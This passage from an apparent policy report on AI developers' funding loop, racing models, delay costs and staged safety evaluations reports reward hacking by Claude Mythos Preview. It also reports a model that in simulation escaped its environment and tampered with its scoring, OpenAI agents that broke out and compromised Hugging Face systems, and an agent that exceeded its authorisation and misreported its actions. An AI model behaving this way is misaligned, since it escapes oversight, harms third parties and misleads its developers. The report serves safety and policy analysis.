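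### Anthropic's plan to "close the loop"

Anthropic's prospectus presents AI that helps build its own successor as central to the company's future. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which each model does a growing share of the work of making the next. Unlike in the funding loop, a model can contribute to its successor in this way without anyone outside the company buying it.

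LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites the prospectus's figure that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code. This doesn't mean that research goes ten times faster. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, examines how work other than coding limits the gain. If researchers spent half their time coding and the other half choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, AI that made the coding instant and changed nothing else would double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

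Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from more compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

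### What the measurements show

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured the pace with Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but its reasons are redacted.

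Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to make up the whole difference, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This is what the arithmetic gives if methods used to account for between half and two thirds of progress.)
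2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods three times as fast then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the boost needed by now is 10 times.

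Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times from internal models. The match with the calculation is suggestive, but the result is very sensitive to the starting estimate. The first two steps give a boost of only 2 to 3 times with METR's low estimate of 1.3, and 16 to 25 times with the high estimate of 3.

If experiments and labour contribute equally to research progress, and AI running on a developer's research chips supplies nearly all the labour, research goes fastest when half of those chips run experiments and the other half run AI researchers. Internal use could therefore grow from a small share of the developer's compute to one of the largest.

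Models have done less well in tests where they work alone. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still did not match its result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

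METR's tests of public models in November gave mixed results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling every 3.6 months. The best models reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers but did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

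These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. Its researchers can choose the questions, hand the coding to AI and throw out bad results, so they can work much faster even with a model that would fail if it ran the project alone. They also have stronger models and far more compute than outside testers. But Owen and Bye found that people had to check every claimed result. Checking takes up some of the time AI saves, which is a reason for caution about the staff's figure of 12 times.

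This evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic gains more from keeping a model than from selling it. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier one, and researchers at Anthropic were using models that customers could also buy. The case for withholding a model depends on how much it adds beyond the best one already on sale, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

### Does the funding loop force a company to release its best model?

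A developer that depends on revenue has to sell a model people will pay for, but that model doesn't have to be its best. A developer six months ahead of everyone else could sell a model three months behind its own best, still have the strongest product on the market, and use the better model for research. It could also use the better model's answers to train a smaller model for sale, which would cost less to serve.

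A developer can hold back its stronger model only while the weaker one it sells can compete. If a rival releases something better, customers start to leave, and the developer has to release the stronger model or lose revenue. Anthropic's lead in early 2026 might have allowed it to hold a model back for commercial reasons, but doing so would have been expensive in its weak third quarter.

The developer also needs enough capital to absorb the lost sales and pay for the chips that run its private model. Anthropic has raised enough money to afford this for a while. Its investors would have to accept slower revenue growth, or accept private evidence of progress, such as the unpublished research Nvidia saw before investing in SSI. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration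 Statement* (2026). Its directors could defend withholding a profitable model on those grounds, though probably not if the only aim was to beat competitors.

A company with a large lead and several years of cash could sell only weaker versions of its best model, and would have good reason to if that model greatly sped up research. A company with close rivals or little cash would have to sell something near its best to keep paying for larger training runs.

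Companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR's assessment covers several unreleased Anthropic models, and the staff's estimate of a 12-fold boost is for internal models. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withholds them for commercial advantage, because staff need time to test every model and prepare its launch, and developers restrict some models on safety grounds.

Whatever a company's reason for keeping its best models private, the public sees less of what AI can do. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up in AI progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. It also rules out an argument that Mowshowitz says one could make from the public models alone, that capabilities jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. A longer delay would hide more. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6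 months, a model six months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about three times as long. Customers, outside researchers and lawmakers would then be judging AI by a model well behind the one the company uses.

Even specialists can misjudge the pace of progress from outside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data.

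## How the loop adds to racing between developers

A developer's ability to hold back a finished model depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Competition becomes a race when each developer takes more risk than it otherwise would because a rival might launch first. Ordinary competition on price and quality doesn't require that extra risk. For example, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. That was 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Customers gained, and OpenAI didn't have to skip any tests to lower the price. It would have been racing if it had cut short its safety tests to launch before Google.

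*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares price wars with races between developers. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. If companies all cut back on safety to go faster, they finish in roughly the same order as if none had, but with riskier products, so both they and the public lose.

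### A race with one finish line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
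- Safety slows a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both start with a safety of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But its AI is also 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for either team, so both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from another 0.01 cut are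 both 0.005.

Each team then has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both had chosen full safety. But the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, teams with no information choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

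| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger here. Adding teams also raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners (a large μ). In that case, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

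Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it chose a higher one, the second team could profitably cut its own safety and win.

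### What the funding loop changes

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race, so no one has to fund a later one. In the funding loop, winners can reinvest what they earn, losers may lose their funding, and another race starts within months.

A company that needs sales to pay for its next model has more to lose from a rival's success, even if it bears the rival no ill will, which means a higher e in the formal model. If two companies know each other's capabilities and dependence on sales raises e from 0.5 to 1, the model's probability of a disaster rises from 42 to 67 percent. Google, which can pay for training from advertising, probably has less at stake in any one launch than OpenAI or Anthropic.

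The money a winner can reinvest gives it an advantage in the next round, though perhaps a small one. Suppose two developers earn $20 billion of gross profit between them, $12 billion of it going to the one that launched first, and both spend it all on their next models. The winner's budget is 50 percent larger. With the illustrative scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the part of its model's loss above the floor is only 2 percent lower than its rival's. If investors then give the winner another $36 billion and the loser nothing, the winner has six times as much to spend and the difference grows to about 9 percent. Investors' reaction can therefore matter much more than sales.

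*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how repeated rounds could leave only a few developers. The cost of a frontier model rises so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra did not know whether it would grow faster than costs. They compare AI to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies accepted heavy losses in the hope of surviving to charge high prices later. A developer that expects only a few companies to survive has a reason to take risks now.

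In 2024, fourteen companies had released models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead a year earlier, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Anthropic's 85 percent gross margin in the first half of 2026 suggests that prices for the best models are no longer so close to cost.

Askell and colleagues use the term "perpetual race" for a contest without a finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Developers have the strongest reason to hurry when the gap between them is small. A perpetual race also has some advantages over a race that ends. A developer that loses one round can recover in the next, and developers can find faults in one model and fix them in its successor, as long as the faults did no irreversible harm.

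### Newer formal models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

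Extra money for every firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms spend enough of the money on safety to make a catastrophe less likely, while above it a catastrophe becomes more likely. The funding loop could therefore make AI development safer when there are few developers and more dangerous when there are many.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how fast three labs would go from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but a lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it gets there earlier.

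| | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the assumed speed for three racing labs from a published scenario, set the strength of the contest to produce that speed, and calculated the other rows from there. The table shows how a race can be much faster than the pace the same companies would choose together, but because it rests on an assumed speed, it is not a forecast.

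Gan expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Danger here means the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For three racing labs, the hurdle is:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.25 percent is the value a lab loses for each month its reward is delayed. This loss counts three times because each lab considers only its own third of the danger its speed adds. The 7.5 percent comes from the better odds of winning the prize. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent because delaying every lab doesn't change any lab's odds.

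Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing and common-rule probabilities in the table. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. Each cause makes the other worse, so neither figure measures the contest's importance on its own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race closer to the funding loop because its two firms earn profits throughout. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. Either firm can slow down or pause at any time.

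If disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race. If it is likely enough, they pace themselves, and in between either outcome is possible. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, both do better pacing together than racing together if the risk of disaster is greater than:

(1 − g) × growth in profits when both race

If racing makes profits grow by 4 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping to that pace together is better than racing once the risk exceeds 2 percent a year. Each firm may still be tempted to break away and take profits from the other.

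Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more likely to race if they care less about future profits. A company running short of cash is in a similar position, because profits three years away don't help it pay next year's compute bill. But firms in their model pay nothing for development and can't run out of money, and labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race. Neither model includes the risk that a company loses one round and can't pay for the next.

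Their result about information differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that in a single race, knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut safety. In a continuing contest, a firm that knows what its rival is doing can slow down without fear that the rival has secretly sped up. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers now release models every few months, so the result for continuing contests seems more relevant to them.

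Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A developer that can copy a leading model cheaply has less reason to be the first to release a risky model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. These games are a weak guide to how a company with lawyers and a board would behave,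 but a real developer that falls behind also loses sales and investors.

### What a month of delay costs

GPT-5 provides a rough price for delay. During its four months as OpenAI's leading model, the company earned about $1.5 billion a month at a gross margin of 30 percent, according to Sevilla and colleagues:

$1.5 billion × 30% = $450 million of gross profit a month

If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for another month and competitors had still forced it to release a successor in December, GPT-5 would have lost a quarter of its lifetime and a quarter of its gross profit. That would have lowered r from about 0.4 to 0.3.

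The $450 million is an upper bound on the gross profit lost in that month, because OpenAI would have kept selling its older models. Its monthly revenue had already passed $1 billion in July, before GPT-5 came out. Even if GPT-5 caused the whole increase to an average of $1.5 billion, a month's delay would have reduced revenue by $500 million and gross profit by $150 million. If only a tenth of the $1.5 billion depended on GPT-5, the lost gross profit would have been $45 million.

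The cost of a delay also depends on whether rivals delay too. If every developer had waited a month, OpenAI would still have earned $1.8 billion of gross profit from GPT-5 over four months, but a month later. At a cost of capital of 10 percent a year, that delay would have cost OpenAI only $15 million.

Higher margins make delay more expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If it had kept its 85 percent margin from the first half of the year, the same upper bound on the cost of delay would be $4.8 billion a month, more than ten times the figure for GPT-5. A company that succeeds in the funding loop therefore has more money to survive a delay, but it could also lose more sales.

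None of this includes customers who leave during the delay and never come back, or investors who lose confidence.

Lost sales look small beside the prize in Gan's calculation. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total monthly revenue averaged about 0.4 percent of the company's value when it listed its shares. If each of three labs lost that share of its total stake for every month of delay, a rough extension of Gan's formula would raise the hurdle from about 8.3 to 9.4 percent. If the prize is as large as Gan assumes, most of the pressure comes from the hope of winning it, and lost sales add about a seventh.

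### Release dates and commercial pressure

Developers often release models at almost the same time. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in one week in early September. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models.

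Chance would produce some of these coincidences. If four companies each release a major model about every nine weeks, any one release has a 30 percent chance of falling in the same week as at least one other company's. All four landing in the same week is much less likely, and two launches within minutes of each other are hard to explain by chance.

Korinek and Vipra note that in August 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o within a week of Google taking first place on a popular ranking of models, and regained the top spot. A company can respond that quickly only if it already has a model nearly ready. It's impossible to tell from the launch date alone whether the company rushed the last tests or had finished them and was waiting for a good moment to launch.

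The gaps between releases are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, GPT-5.2 came out 126 days after that, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out only 56 days later. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in 112 days. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised coding model, and a small update may need less testing than a large one. Developers also work on several models at once, so a model released two months after the previous one may have been in development for longer than that.

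Executives have described the pressure more directly. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the pressure "to survive economically, while also keeping our values" is incredible. He immediately added that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year, so he was talking about the funding loop as well as the contest to build the most powerful AI. He had said earlier that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing as a company".

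Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as more careful than its competitors, and his remarks don't show that it ever released a model too soon. Still, a chief executive gains little by telling customers and investors that safety and commercial survival conflict.

In the clearest recent example of a company resisting the pressure, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, shortly before its developer conference on 29 September. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI instead released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and its always-on Dots agents. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the conference. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (新智元, 2026),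 which relies partly on leaks, reports that the new model fixed the fault.

The decision may have cost OpenAI money. If its internal forecast assumed an October launch, the model's absence could explain part of that autumn's revenue shortfall, although sales stayed flat after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

### When customers reward caution

Customers want models that work, so a developer can lose sales by releasing a bad one. Askell and colleagues explain that this is enough to make companies careful only when customers can tell how safe a product is and prefer the safer one. The company must also expect unsafe products to lead to lost sales, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or stricter regulation, and it must care about those future consequences.

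GPT-6.1 Astra met these conditions fairly well. An agent that exceeds its authority and hides what it did could delete a customer's files or leak its data, and the customer would know whom to blame. 梁 reports that some investment bank analysts thought the delay made commercial sense, because OpenAI could have faced penalties, claims from customers and a lasting loss of trust. Anthropic's business customers could also leave if a model proved unreliable.

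The reward for caution depends on how many customers a failure would drive away. If a failure would make 5 percent of customers leave for a year, it would cost OpenAI about $270 million in gross profit. Since a month's delay to GPT-5 would cost an estimated $150 million, an extra month of testing would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of that failure by at least 56 percentage points. If half the customers would leave, the failure would cost $2.7 billion, and lowering its chance by 6 points would be enough. A company that considers only profit therefore has good reason to test for disasters that would ruin its business, and much less reason to look for moderate faults.

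That calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. Criminals might use a model to attack a hospital that was never the developer's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Askell and colleagues add that a company can't pay for damage larger than everything it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst catastrophes. They think the pharmaceutical industry avoids a similar race mainly because regulation and liability make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

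### Leaders, investors and states

A developer with a large lead can take more time over safety. Askell and colleagues cite research showing that the front-runner in a perpetual race has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety also rises with its lead. If the funding loop widened one developer's lead with each round, it could eventually ease the race, but it would also leave that developer with great economic power.

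No developer had a clear lead in late 2026. In early November, 新智元 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had just retaken first place. In a comparison published on 26 November, Parekh gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score. With three companies this close, each can expect a rival to overtake it within months if it waits.

Developers would race even without product revenue. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams sell nothing before the finish, and in Gan's model, labs race for a prize at the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes rivals that deploy AI early no matter how large the possible catastrophe, because waiting doesn't protect them from a disaster caused by someone else. Investors have given SSI billions of dollars though it has no product on sale, and governments may support AI for military reasons. The *International AI Safety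 Report 2026* says countries may face the same trade-off between speed and safety if they think others are not taking similar precautions.

Selling models can even slow research, because it uses chips, so the funding loop may affect the race most by changing how many companies can take part. Without sales, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have found it much harder to raise the tens of billions they now spend each year, and the frontier might consist of Google, Meta and whatever governments chose to fund. Gan finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The loop could later reduce the number of competitors again, if companies that fall behind for a few generations of models can no longer pay for the next one. Before that happens, the companies close to failure would have the least to lose from taking a risk.

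## How safety evaluations fit into staged release

Safety evaluations test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards hold. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model or adds functions in steps, and runs checks between the steps. The developer loses some chip time if a fault turns up during training, and loses sales as well if the same fault turns up in a finished model.

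| When | What testers look for | Who tests | What a bad result should trigger | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During training | Cheating on tasks, early signs of dangerous skills | Training staff and automated monitors | Going back to an earlier version, or a pause | Chip time |
| Before internal use | Whether the model oversteps its instructions | The company's safety staff | Keeping the model isolated | Slower research |
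| Before limited outside access | Dangerous skills with the safeguards off | Government institutes, nonprofits, contractors | A smaller group of users, or fewer functions | Staff time |
| Before general sale | Whether users can get round the safeguards | Company staff and hired attackers | A delay, or a restricted version | Sales |
| After release | Misuse, and faults that earlier tests missed | Monitoring systems, customers, researchers | Repair, restriction or withdrawal | Serving costs, customers' trust |

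### From training to internal use

If the scoring in reinforcement learning has a flaw, a model can learn to get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic saw signs of this in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and it padded its answers with caveats to gain a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, according to its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company has not said how large the run was, but if it used a whole one-gigawatt data centre, three days would cost about $70 million at the earlier estimate of $8.5 billion a year.

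By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic later ran an experiment to see how much these flaws matter. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less. A flaw in training can therefore turn into a much broader fault later, when it is harder to trace.

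A company's own staff usually start using a model well before customers do, but until 2026 developers timed most of their tests to the public launch. The weakness of this approach became clear that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been monitoring internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every internal run in which a model could use tools.

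OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, restarting that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for the company's expanded monitoring at about 20 percent of the compute being monitored. If an alert looks serious and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also introduced a requirement that a model pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developer intends, before staff can use it (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

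Holding a model back from researchers slows their work. Suppose the next model needs six months of research at the normal pace, and a newly finished internal model would double that pace. If researchers use the internal model immediately, the work takes three months. If the company tests it for two weeks first, the work takes three months and one week. The delay is only half as long as the test because research continues at the old pace during testing.

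Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If it decides between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, so the model can already be in use inside Anthropic when the 30 days begin.

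### From outside testers to customers

Outside testers often get a model with its safeguards switched off so they can measure its full ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks on computer networks. The model completed one called Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

Such tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it wrote new rules. Testers should now have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, before the real test. They should also check that each challenge has a solution, since agents that face an impossible task tend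 to look for ways around it.

Before general sale, the developer tests the product as customers will get it, including its safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected prompts designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in the hardest tasks of the test that had gone wrong at Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A bad result can delay the release, and a month's delay to GPT-5 would have cost between about $45 million and $450 million in gross profit.

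Monitoring continues after launch, and it costs money every time a customer uses the model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for misbehaviour, which it says takes significant compute, though it has not published a figure. If monitoring added 20 percent to the cost of serving everything a company sells, a company with GPT-5's gross margin of 30 percent would spend $70 of every $100 of revenue on serving and another $14 on monitoring, which is nearly half of its gross profit. At Anthropic's margin of 85 percent, monitoring would take only $3 of the $85 gross profit. Monitoring therefore uses up a much larger share of the money for the next model at a company with thin margins.

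### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. To set one, the company describes a harm, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, and works out which abilities would make that harm possible. Because nobody can safely test the harm itself, the company chooses tests of those abilities as indirect evidence and decides what results would count as crossing the threshold.

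OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability could open new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

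A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It therefore paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules.

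Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold, which no earlier model had crossed. This caused some delay, but OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough and put the model on general sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

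Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- having enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of the next model;
- automating research, or dramatically speeding it up, starting with AI research itself.

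For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

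Anthropic told investors it might soon meet the research threshold, which has been hard to define. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Models can meet the threshold either by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or by doubling the rate of progress. In the policy's example of doubling, compute and methods each used to improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, and doubling the rate would make that gain 81-fold.

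Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, AI research and models that might resist human control. It sets alert levels below the thresholds so that staff have time to prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a written case for its safety before releasing it. This version extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

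### GPT-2 in four steps

The best-known early staged release was OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. The model could write several paragraphs that people might mistake for human work, and OpenAI worried that others would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate people online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. OpenAI had trained four versions of the model. It released only the smallest at first, then the others in order of size over almost nine months.

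| Released in 2019 | Parameters (millions) | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 | |
| May | 355 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 6.72 |
| November | about 1,500 | 6.91 |

OpenAI was publishing the models' weights, which it could not take back, so waiting was its main means of control. Each release let outsiders study a weaker model before the next, stronger one came out. The scores in the table come from researchers at Cornell University, who asked readers how credible they found the text. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95 percent of the time, but thought this was too unreliable for the detector to be used on its own.

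The credibility scores helped OpenAI decide to release the largest version. The score had risen by 0.65 between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions, but rose by only 0.19 between the latter and the largest. By November OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this was limited reassurance because people who post machine-written spam have no reason to announce it. OpenAI was losing control over access in any case, since two students at Brown University had released their own copy of the largest version in August, which they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing.

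Some researchers called GPT-2's staged release a publicity stunt, or complained that it kept the model from academics who could have studied its risks. The delay did little harm to OpenAI's business, because the company had no product to sell and no customers waiting. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading product for only four months. If OpenAI had staged its release over nine months, as it did with GPT-2, a better model would have replaced GPT-5 before most customers had seen the full version.

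### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

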